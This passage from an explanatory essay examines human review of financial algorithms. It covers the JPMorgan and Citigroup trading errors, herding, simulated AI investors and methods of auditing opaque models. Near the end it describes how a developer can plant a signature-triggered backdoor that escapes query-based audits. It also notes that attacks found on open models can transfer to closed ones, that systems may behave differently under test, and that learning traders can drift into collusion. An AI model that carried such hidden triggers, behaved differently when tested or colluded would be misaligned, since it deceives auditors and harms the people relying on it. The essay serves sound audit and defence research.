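The model's reviewers were in a better position, but they seem to have examined the method rather than the spreadsheet that implemented it. Forensic Legibility argues that the review asked whether the new method was defensible and gave too little weight to the fact that it came from the office whose positions it would make look safer. A spreadsheet can compute something different from the defensible method it is meant to follow, much as OpenAI's formal proofs did not always match the written ones. Forensic Legibility adds that people disputed whether the formula was an honest mistake or manipulation. The arithmetic can't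 settle that, but a reviewer who tested the formula would have caught the problem in either case.

A reviewer could test the spreadsheet by entering 100 and 110 and comparing the answer with a hand calculation. The reviewer could also run the model on past prices and count how often losses exceeded its VaR. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR on about 12 or 13 days. If the model halved volatility and daily results followed a normal distribution, losses would exceed the reported VaR on about 51 days. A reviewer could see from that count that something was badly wrong, without opening the spreadsheet and before the model went into use.

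The faulty formula weakened one warning about the trades, but a correct VaR might not have prevented the loss. The bank's task force also found that the office's risk committee met infrequently and that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built the position. A higher VaR would have gone to people poorly placed to act on it.

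JPMorgan Chase announced in its *Form 8-K* (2013) that a board committee agreed with the substance of the task force's report. The committee wanted directors to receive more systematic reports on model risk and model approvals. The board also halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012, to $11.5 million, partly because he bore ultimate responsibility for the failures. He could bear that responsibility even if he was never in a position to check the formula.

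### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's trader had to check only one number. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the desk's order system, PTE, directly. PTE had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for its size in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units.

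Each unit was worth $7,684.40, which makes the basket worth about $446 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of British financial firms, puts it at $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large banks and investment firms, also investigated the incident, and much of the detail below comes from its *Final Notice* (2024).

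The trader checked the basket's value before going on, but in a field that was not working. PTE should have multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price. The price feed was down, so PTE used −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Because the field only repeated the number the trader had typed, checking it could not show that the number was in the wrong box. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader did not look at them.

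PTE then opened a window that listed 711 warnings and showed 18 at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The trader could override 646 of them, called soft blocks, but not the other 65, called hard blocks. The most useful warning, that the basket exceeded $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. Instead of the total, it showed the message "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("Wave notional" is the value of the whole basket). The trader could have cancelled everything, but overrode the soft blocks without scrolling down.

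PTE then displayed a final confirmation screen with the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", although the total was nearly 3,400 times the intended sale. Bad design would explain most of the error if the trader had not seen this final screen.

The regulators do not explain why the trader missed so large a number, but habit is a plausible reason. In November 2020, another order from the same desk had gone wrong after a warning window was closed by a trader, who said such windows appeared often. Users of Claude Code who stop reading its permission prompts are in a similar position. The trader in 2022 had also just seen the expected figure of 58 million and may have thought the size was already checked.

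### What stopped the sale

Automatic controls removed most of the basket, as the FCA's figures show.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent on to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196bn |
| Not accepted by that system | 7 | $7bn |
| Sent for execution | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended automatically during execution | 242 | $163bn |
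| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The last three values don't quite add up, since $189 billion less $163 billion is $26 billion. The missing $1.4 billion equals the amount Citigroup sold, which may explain the difference.

Citigroup sold so little of the $189 billion largely because the trader had chosen an execution algorithm that spread each order over the rest of the day according to the stock's usual trading pattern. In just under 14 minutes, the algorithm sold less than 1% of what it had received, which was still 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. Knight's router, by contrast, sent child orders in rapid succession. Citigroup's algorithm worked as the firm expected, and its slowness gave people time to notice the mistake.

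The staff responsible for monitoring orders did not notice the mistake. The team that normally monitored the desk was on leave, and another team had taken over eight minutes before the window of warnings appeared. Within six seconds, the replacement team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but it did not pass them on. When European share prices fell, it telephoned trading desks and read the news to find out why, while its own firm was selling. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

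The trader found the error at 9:07, while checking a colleague's booking in a separate risk system. The trader expected the system to show a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if share prices rose. Instead, it showed an $800 million position that would gain if prices fell and was growing fast. Like the hotline staff in Allegheny County, the trader had independent evidence and a clear idea of what it should show. The trader cancelled the orders at 9:10, after several attempts.

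By then an index of European shares outside Britain had briefly fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA says the sale "coincided" with the fall but does not call the sale the cause. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the sale. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a block since May 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but nobody had extended it to London. Even that block would have let through a mistaken order for $3 billion. London's soft limit of $100 million could catch an error of that size, but only if the trader heeded the warning.

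The London desk had a hard block on single orders, but its $2 billion limit was too high to be effective, according to the FCA. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident. The high limit and the looser threshold allowed more of the mistaken orders through. Citigroup later cut the single-order limit to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%.

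Citigroup's own auditors had already reported in August 2020 that nobody checked whether traders' overrides of soft warnings in PTE and another system were appropriate, and that erroneous orders might disrupt the market. In a separate system for quoting prices to clients, traders changed a size limit about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without committee approval, which they did not know Citigroup's rules required.

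A fault at Citigroup in May 2021 was more like Knight's. Citigroup had switched off a check on orders because another system already performed it, but a software bug also disabled a check for duplicate orders. One client's order then generated more than a million child orders, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring staff did not, because the disabled check could not send them an alert. Bainbridge had raised this problem when she asked who would notice if an alarm failed.

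### How much of this was opacity?

None of the three failures involved an algorithm too complex for people to understand. Citigroup's final confirmation showed the most important fact, the total in dollars. At JPMorgan, executives who saw only the VaR could not tell how the formula had produced it, but a reviewer with the spreadsheet and a calculator could. Knight's code was readable too, but for 45 minutes its staff could not work out what the system was doing because they lacked time and useful information. Without the time pressure, they could have compared the servers and found the fault.

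All three firms could have caught the error with a quick check that didn't require understanding a complex model, so these cases are limited evidence about human sign-off on algorithms that really are too complex to follow. For those algorithms, such a check may not exist, and more careful reviewers would not necessarily do better. The cases also don't show how often human review catches errors, because regulators investigate the mistakes that get through. Nobody has counted the wrong orders that traders cancelled after a warning or the faulty formulas that model reviewers sent back.

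The remedies also differ. Knight needed a second person to check the installation. JPMorgan already had reviewers, and another one who read the same description of the method might have approved it too. The reviewers needed to test what the spreadsheet computed. At Citigroup, the trader had 711 warnings, more than anyone would read, so adding another would not have helped. A single message showing the basket's total before that list might have worked better, but the trader also clicked past the confirmation that showed the total. A limit that the trader could not override was the safer choice for an error of that size.

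The PRA found that Citigroup tested its systems one by one and never followed a trade through all of them, a weakness that would also matter for opaque algorithms. In May 2022 the execution algorithm processed the orders it received as designed. It could have passed a test on its own, because the mistake was in the orders PTE had sent it.

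## Can approving algorithms one at a time keep a market stable?

Citigroup could at least have tested its own systems together. Nobody can do that for a whole market, because the algorithms belong to competing firms that keep their code and positions secret. Each firm approves its own algorithms assuming that other traders will behave roughly as they have before. That assumption can fail if many firms have approved similar algorithms. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* makes the general point that firms' collective behaviour can threaten the financial system even when authorities have kept the risks at each firm under control.

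### Three funds with the same limit

Funds that study the same data tend to find the same signals and so hold similar shares. Many also have limits that force them to sell after losses. If several funds reach their limits together, their sales lower the prices of the shares they hold, which causes new losses and more selling.

In an invented example, three funds each have $100 million of their own money and $300 million of borrowed money, all invested in the same shares. Each has a rule limiting its holdings to four times its own money. In this example, every $50 million of sales lowers the price by 1%.

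Bad news now lowers the price by 1%. Each fund loses $4 million, which leaves it with $96 million of its own money and $396 million of shares. Its limit is now $384 million, so it must sell $12 million. If only one fund held these shares, its sale would lower the price by another 0.24%. But the three funds together sell $36 million, which lowers the price by another 0.72%, and the new loss puts all three over their limits again.

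| | One fund | Three funds |
|---|---|---|
| Fall caused by the news | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Fall caused by the first round of sales | 0.24% | 0.72% |
| Second round | 0.06% | 0.50% |
| Third round | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| Total fall when the selling ends | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Share of its own money each fund loses | 5% | 12% |

With five funds, each of the first few rounds would be bigger than the one before. The Flash Crash was also self-reinforcing, although the program in that case reacted to trading volume rather than price.

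A reviewer at any of these funds would probably approve the limit, since it stops the fund from borrowing too much and does little harm if only one fund uses it. To see the danger, she would need to know how much the other funds hold and when they will sell, which they do not disclose. She could assume the worst and insist on smaller positions, but her fund would then earn less than its competitors while the market stayed calm.

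### The quantitative funds' losses in August 2007

Something like this probably happened in the week of 6 August 2007, when some hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily. These funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold short (borrowed and sold) those rated as expensive, so that a general rise or fall in the market would hardly affect them. The S&P 500 index rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday of that week, while the funds were losing money.

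Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, of MIT, tried to reconstruct the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). They could not see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and sold short those that had done best. It lost 1.2% on Tuesday, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday. Its average profit that year was 0.13% a day, so Thursday's loss equaled about 22 days of average profit.

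Borrowing made such losses much worse. In 1995 the same strategy would have earned 1.38% a day before costs, but its profits shrank over the years, and funds could keep up their returns only by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo considered a fund with $8 of positions, long and short together, for every dollar of its own, which multiplied the simulated returns by four. That fund would have lost about a quarter of its money in three days. If it had closed all its positions on Thursday evening to stay within a loss limit, it would have missed Friday's gain of almost 24%.

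Khandani and Lo inferred from this pattern that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had sold a similar portfolio in a hurry. They thought losses in an unrelated market had probably forced the seller to raise cash or reduce its risk. Its trades lowered the prices of shares that other funds also held and raised the prices of shares they had sold short. Those funds then reached their own limits and sold too. The rebound on Friday supports this account, because prices would be unlikely to recover so quickly if they had fallen on bad news about the companies.

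The account is still a hypothesis. Khandani and Lo did not identify the first seller or observe any fund reaching its limit, and their one-day strategy was a stand-in for models that often held shares for much longer. In a 2011 follow-up paper, they simulated portfolios built on five common measures used to pick shares, and also examined records of individual trades. They found signs that funds had been reducing positions based on these measures since July, with a burst of selling that lasted from the market's opening on 6 August until about 1 pm. They also inferred that traders who normally step in as buyers temporarily withdrew starting on 8 August, but they called all these conclusions conjectures.

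If they are right, the funds' algorithms did roughly what their firms had approved. A reviewer could have tested any one algorithm on the previous ten years of prices without seeing a week like this, because fewer funds held such positions then and those funds borrowed less.

### Simulated investors in a mutual fund

The funds of 2007 followed rules that people had chosen, but newer trading systems can learn their own. A reviewer who knows exactly how such a system was trained may still not know what it will do in a crisis. In *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested how two kinds of AI investor behave in a situation that can turn into a run.

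In their game, 50 investors own equal shares in a mutual fund, and 30 of them must each decide whether to redeem now or stay. An investor who redeems gets 1. The fund has to sell 1.25 worth of assets to pay her, and those who stay bear the cost. If *W* investors redeem, each of those who stay gets

2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

where *θ*, between 0 and 1, measures how good the fund's investments are. At *θ* = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and about 0.79 if all 29 others do. The best choice therefore depends on what an investor expects the others to do. Below *θ* = 0.5 redeeming is always better, and above about 0.77 staying is.

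Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. A Q-learning agent estimates the payoff of each action at each level of *θ*. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less often as training goes on. After each round, it moves its estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. The agents trained for 500,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times.

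The other investors were language models. The researchers sent the rules of the game to DeepSeek's R1 model 30 separate times, once per investor, and read the reasoning it wrote before each decision.

The Q-learning agents and the language-model agents both redeemed when the fund was weak and stayed when it was strong. In between, the Q-learning agents all switched together, at a *θ* of about 0.56. The language-model agents split between redeeming and staying, although they were copies of one model with identical instructions. Some expected the others to stay, some expected them to redeem, and others planned for the worst case.

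The researchers then added the risk of default by having the fund's investments return 2 with probability *θ* and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. The language-model agents calculated the average and behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learning agents began to redeem even from strong funds, where staying was better whatever the others did. They switched to staying only when *θ* reached about 0.85.

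Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on any stove lid again. At *θ* = 0.8, for example, an agent may have correctly learned that staying pays 1.6 on average. Each default cuts this estimate by a tenth, so five in a row reduce it to 0.94, less than the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. The chance of five defaults in a row is one in 3,125, but the agents meet each value of *θ* about 20,000 times. Once an agent prefers to redeem, it rarely tries staying again, so it has little chance to correct its estimate. As more agents redeem, staying also becomes less profitable for the rest.

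At *θ* = 0.8 the agents first learned to stay, as they should, and shifted to redeeming only later in training. A reviewer who tested them before the shift would have seen sensible investors and might have approved them. Slower learning delayed the change but, according to Anand and colleagues, did not remove its cause. Smaller losses helped more. When a default returned 0.75 instead of nothing, with the same average return, the agents no longer redeemed where staying was always better.

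### Algorithms that learn to collude

Learning algorithms can also harm a market while making money for their owners. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulate a market where a few Q-learning traders know something about an asset's true value and others trade for unrelated reasons. The informed traders make money by buying when the asset is underpriced, but the more they buy, the more the price reflects what they know. Competing traders would normally buy until little profit was left. If they all hold back, each earns more, but everyone else learns less from the price about what the asset is worth.

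The simulated traders learned to hold back even though they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens. In fairly quiet markets, the algorithms learned to treat an unusually large price movement as a sign that one of them had traded too aggressively. They then traded aggressively themselves for a while, which made it unprofitable for any of them to stop holding back. The researchers call this collusion through artificial intelligence.

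They call the other route artificial stupidity. In a noisy market, an aggressive trade sometimes loses a lot through bad luck, and an algorithm that gives up on such trades too soon never learns that they are profitable on average. If all the traders use algorithms with this bias, they all trade cautiously and profit from it. Anand and colleagues point out that the bias resembles the one in the mutual fund game, but that there it left the investors worse off.

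A firm that reviewed one of these traders on its own would find a profitable, cautious algorithm that sent no messages to competitors and had no instruction to collude. The firm's reviewers and shareholders would have no reason to object, but other traders and anyone who relies on the price would be worse off.

### What simulations can show

In a simulation, researchers can see every position, change one condition at a time and run the crisis again, which the investigators of 2007 could not do. Anand and colleagues changed only the default risk, so they could show that it caused the excess redemptions.

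But these results do not show how likely such behaviour is in a real market. Q-learning is much simpler than the systems a large trading firm would use, and the simulated markets kept the same rules for hundreds of thousands of rounds, unlike real markets. No manager could switch off an agent that kept redeeming from a sound fund. The language-model results also come from a single model and depend partly on wording. When the researchers removed all mention of funds and investing from the instructions, fewer agents chose the equivalent of redeeming. They suspect that financial language triggers cautious behaviour the model learned in training.

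The experiments are most useful for identifying what can go wrong and which conditions make it more likely. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios. The work is called Project Logos, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

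### What the Bank of England has found so far

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for risks to the British financial system as a whole. On 1 April 2026 it said that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that threatened the system, but that this risk could rise rapidly. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank was using simulations to test for herding that could worsen a sell-off. The Bank was responding to a parliamentary committee that had accused it of waiting to see what happened.

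As of November 2026, the FPC still considered the use of AI agents in the financial system's most important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter. The FPC warned that agents reacting to the same information could move deposits and investments faster than banks and regulators can respond, even if every agent does what its owner intended. Approving algorithms one firm at a time does not address this risk.

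Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. 46% used agents that can act within set restrictions, and 22% used agents with what the survey called conditional autonomy. Only 2%, or about two firms, gave agents broad autonomy. The survey covers financial services in general and only the firms that chose to answer, so it does not show how much agents do in trading.

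Jonathan Hall, a member of the FPC and a former trader, has made the most detailed argument for worrying about trading agents in particular. In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he imagined a neural network that judges what shares are worth better than people do. Investors would move their money to it and to others like it, and human traders would leave the market. Prices would be more accurate in normal times, but the remaining traders would be more alike. As more money followed the same strategy, they would also have to borrow more to keep up their returns, as the funds did before August 2007.

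Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund founded by some of the most admired people in finance, including Nobel laureates. Banks and other funds hired mathematicians to make similar trades, and after the Russian crisis of 1998 the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. He also worried about algorithms that profit by predicting other traders' sales. In the three-fund example, such an algorithm would predict that the funds were about to sell and sell first, pushing the price down further.

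He stressed that these were possibilities and that he saw none of them in markets at the time. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank still saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as reported by Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In his speech of 11 November 2026, listed among the Bank of England's *Speeches* as *Principals and Agents*, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

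No regulator is known to have traced a market disruption to modern AI. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, attribute the sharp fall in share prices in the autumn of 2026 to investors' doubts about the prospects of AI companies, which are separate from how trading algorithms behave. The lack of a known case is somewhat reassuring, especially while few firms give agents much freedom. It would be more reassuring if causes were easier to establish than they were after the Flash Crash.

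Crowded positions can also cause trouble without any AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes a small number of hedge funds that borrow heavily to make similar trades in several countries' government bonds. After war broke out in the Middle East early that year, hedge funds cut their borrowing, which amplified price movements in British government bonds. The market coped, partly because other funds had become more resilient since earlier crises.

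### Few models or many

Many firms may come to build on the same few AI models. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) already notes a heavy reliance on a few outside providers and treats it as an operational risk. An outage at one provider may cut off a service to many banks at once. Herding is a different danger because it could happen even when every firm's system is working perfectly, if they all recommend the same sale.

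It is unclear how far sharing a model leads agents to make the same decisions. The 30 copies of DeepSeek's model disagreed when the game gave them no clear basis for predicting each other. In another version, each agent got its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ* and knew that the others did too. The copies all reasoned the same way, but at a *θ* of 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed because their estimates differed. Private estimates also kept the Q-learning agents from all redeeming, although more of them redeemed than theory predicts. On this evidence, an agent's information may affect its decision as much as the model it runs on.

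AI could therefore plausibly steady markets if firms use varied models and information. Suppose a fourth investor in the earlier example has a different model and buys $20 million of the shares each time the price falls by 1%. The three funds keep the same limit, but the total fall is now about 1.4% instead of 3.1%. Hall accepts that a market with no human traders might be as diverse as today's.

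But he expects the opposite. He argues that part of the variety in today's markets comes from the limits of human traders, who each notice and understand different things. Once firms agree on the best way to build a trading model and every model can take in all the available data, nobody will have a financial reason to back a worse one, even if the market would be safer for it. He calls this an intuition about the future, and the experiments can't settle it because each simulated fund had only one kind of AI investor.

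Using different models would also not be enough if firms held similar positions. Khandani and Lo's strategy was far simpler than the ones real funds used, yet it lost money on the same days as those funds. Two firms can carefully approve completely different programs and not discover that they own the same shares until both are selling.

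## What can an audit establish about an opaque algorithm?

An audit is an examination of a system by people who did not build it. It can succeed even if nobody understands the algorithm, as long as the auditor gets the evidence needed to answer her question. An auditor who could see both firms' holdings would quickly spot the shared positions without reading either program, but she would probably miss them if she could read only the programs.

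An audit therefore has to start with a specific question. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against a specific claim, with a defined scope and criteria. No evidence could settle whether the bank's credit model is "safe", but an auditor could test whether it gives a wrong score to fewer than one applicant in a thousand. The bank would first have to say what counts as wrong, such as a score that includes somebody else's debts.

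*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. The last column gives the equivalent for the bank's model.

| Access | What the auditor can use | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of her choice and the resulting outputs | Invented applications and their scores |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well | A few of the model's intermediate values |
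| White-box | The whole model, including its weights, which she can also retrain | A working copy of the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, internal test results | Past loan files and the developers' notes |

### What each kind of evidence shows

Queries are the weakest form of access to a model, but they can reveal a lot. The auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's district. If one district consistently scores a few points lower, she has found a bias that the credit officer could not have seen in any single file. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least this much access, because the answers come from the actual system and show how it would behave in use. A developer's description might be wrong or out of date.

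Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful, but object that auditors can only guess which inputs to try. Even if each of the model's two thousand variables could take only two values, there would be about 10⁶⁰² possible applicants. The model might treat the districts equally in all 1,000 pairs and still penalise self-employed people under thirty from one of them. The auditor also can't separate the model from the rest of the system. If the bank has added a rule that corrects the scores for that district, she will find no bias, but the bias will return if someone removes the rule. And a developer who knows the test questions in advance can correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the others.

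With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures more systematically. A computer can use the model's weights to calculate how the score would change if each input moved slightly, then adjust the inputs step by step to search for an applicant whom the model scores absurdly. Attacks developed this way can also work on closed models. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading language models of 2023, by developing inputs on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

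White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get from queries. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could try many conversations without seeing this happen, but the next one might be different. If she can't train a classifier to tell from the chatbot's internal state whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative, the chatbot probably isn't using that information, though a better classifier might still succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that analysing a large model thoroughly is an unsolved problem.

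Some causes of a model's behavior lie outside the model. No study of the pneumonia model's weights would have revealed that asthma patients survived because they received intensive care. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Records also show what developers knew. If the bank's own tests revealed the district bias a year ago and nobody acted, an auditor can learn that only from the bank's files.

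None of this shows whether the scores predict repayment accurately. For that, the auditor needs evidence of which borrowers repaid, which is slow to arrive and incomplete. Real use can also reveal faults that nobody tested for. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests.

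The most independent auditors usually have the weakest evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that after an incident, the model's owner can typically examine everything, while a company using somebody else's model has its own logs, instructions and settings, but not the weights or training data. A regulator has only the inputs, the outputs and whatever else outsiders can observe, unless the owner cooperates. Outsiders also depend on the developer before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced AI systems rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training.

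Developers have a serious reason to limit auditors' access, since a leaked model can't be recalled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) accepts that giving outsiders no access before release minimises the security risk. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors could run their analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants. They concede that nobody has yet designed a remote system that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

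### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 applicants at random, traces their debts, and finds that the model used the right ones every time. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.1%. In general, *n* independent tests without a failure give an upper bound of approximately

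3 ÷ *n*

If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

An error rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 wrong scores in a million. To lower the bound to one in a million, she would need about three million tests without an error. The model could produce the scores quickly, but somebody has to work out the right answer for each. If that takes an officer an afternoon, as tracing the stray debts would, 3,000 checks would take her twelve years and three million would take twelve thousand years.

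The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor tests 100 variations on each of 30 applications, and the variations tend to pass or fail together, her 3,000 tests may be little more informative than 30 independent ones. Thirty clean tests only show that the failure rate is below about 10%. Small groups pose a similar problem even when the tests are independent. If she tests 3,000 separate applicants and 1% of them have recently moved house, only about 30 tests concern such people, so she learns little about how the model treats them.

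Even a correct bound can stop holding when conditions change. Suppose the model picks up the wrong debts for 5% of people who have just moved and 0.02% of everyone else. If movers are 1% of applicants, the overall failure rate is about 0.07%, which is under the bound. If the bank then advertises loans to new tenants and movers become 20% of applicants, the same model's failure rate rises to about 1%.

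A bound from testing means even less if the system behaves differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software ran the full emission controls only when the car's movements matched an official laboratory test. Regulators could have repeated that test three thousand times with a clean result each time. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University attached portable equipment to two of the company's models, drove them on ordinary roads, and measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit. Those measurements showed that something was wrong, and others later found the cause by examining the engine software, which contained code that recognised the test.

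An AI system might respond differently to test questions because they don't look like ordinary ones, even if no one intended it to. An auditor can reduce this risk by drawing her tests from real use and not announcing them, but she can't rule it out by adding more tests of the same kind.

### The credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors in mortgage securities relied on credit ratings, a form of audit that few of them could have repeated. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments in layers. The lowest layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only after the ones below it were gone. Rating agencies such as Moody's, which the sellers paid, gave most of the top layers their best grade, AAA.

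The safety of a top layer depends heavily on whether the loans default together. Suppose a pool holds 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default in a given year, and the top layer loses money only if at least 16 default. If defaults are independent, the top layer has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of losing money that year. But suppose instead that house prices fall in one year out of ten, and that each mortgage has a 20% chance of default in those years and about a 3.3% chance in the others. The average is still 5%, but the top layer now loses money in about one year out of eleven.

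An agency could check every loan file, get every default rate right, and still be wrong about the top layer by a factor of more than 2,000. Past outcomes might not reveal the error either, since about a third of ten-year records would contain no bad year.

The models of the time made this kind of mistake. They underestimated how closely losses would move together in a crisis, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

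More realistic assumptions about house prices would have prevented much of this. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2010), Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge describe a problem that would remain even if an agency's assumptions were perfect. A dishonest seller could hide bad assets in such products so well that nobody could find the pattern in a reasonable time, even with a full list of each product's contents.

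Suppose a bank has 1,000 groups of mortgages, and buyers know that 100 are bad but only the bank knows which ones. The bank sells bundles that each draw on 50 groups, and one group can back several bundles. If the bank mixed the groups at random, each bundle would have about five bad ones, and buyers could allow for that in the price. Instead, the bank puts fifteen bad groups into each of a few bundles, which makes those bundles much more likely to fail.

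The only trace of this in the documents is that certain groups appear together in the same few bundles more often than chance would explain. There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to pick 100 groups from 1,000, so buyers cannot try them all. Faster methods can find a conspicuous cluster, but computer scientists know of no method for finding fainter ones whose running time stays manageable as the number of assets grows. The numbers here are only illustrative, and a computer might well succeed with numbers this small.

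Arora and colleagues assume that no such method exists. Nobody has proved this, although modern cryptography depends on similar unproven assumptions. The result also depends on the seller knowing more than the buyers and choosing the mix himself. A buyer who investigates the mortgages directly can find bad ones without looking for a pattern, much as the hotline staff in Allegheny County looked up a family's records. A neutral party could prevent the seller from arranging the mortgages by assigning them to bundles at random. The paper shows that such a fraud is possible in theory, but it does not show that any bank committed it before 2008.

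### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved a related result about machine learning in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company's model performs well in every test but contains a backdoor that lets anyone who knows a secret get an application approved by making tiny changes to it.

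One way to alter the model uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. The altered model checks whether the least important details of an application, such as the last digits of the amounts, form a valid signature. If they do, it approves the loan; otherwise it gives the ordinary score. An auditor who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to notice any difference. If signatures are as hard to forge as internet security requires, she will not find one even in three trillion tests.

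An auditor who opened that model might notice the machinery that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built another backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with all the weights and the training data. It works for certain simple models whose training starts from random numbers. The company chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, then trains the model normally. An auditor could tell these numbers from truly random ones only by solving a mathematical problem that specialists believe is infeasible to solve.

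That belief is unproven too, and the white-box proof does not cover the large neural networks behind today's chatbots. Both constructions also need a skilled and dishonest developer, so they give no reason to think that ordinary mistakes are equally hard to find.

The bank also has defences that don't require finding the backdoor. It could train the model itself, or supply the random numbers and verify that the company used them. It could alter the unimportant digits of every application before scoring it, which would spoil a signature hidden there. In 2024 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues showed that a user can remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it if the true relationship between inputs and answers is simple enough. These defences suggest that controlling how a developer trains a model can give assurance that no examination of the finished model provides.

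### The dispute over trading firms' source code

Few firms hide faults so carefully. Knight Capital's old Power Peg function was in its code, where anyone who looked could have read it. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask for a trading program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, when they want to know why it went wrong.

In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required many firms that trade by algorithm to preserve their source code and its history, and to let the CFTC or the Justice Department inspect it on request, like other business records. At the time, the CFTC needed a subpoena to see source code. After the industry protested, the CFTC voted two to one in November 2016 to issue a revised proposal. Under this version, the commissioners would have had to approve each request, but they could have used either a subpoena or a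 "special call", a demand for information that doesn't have to be part of an enforcement case.

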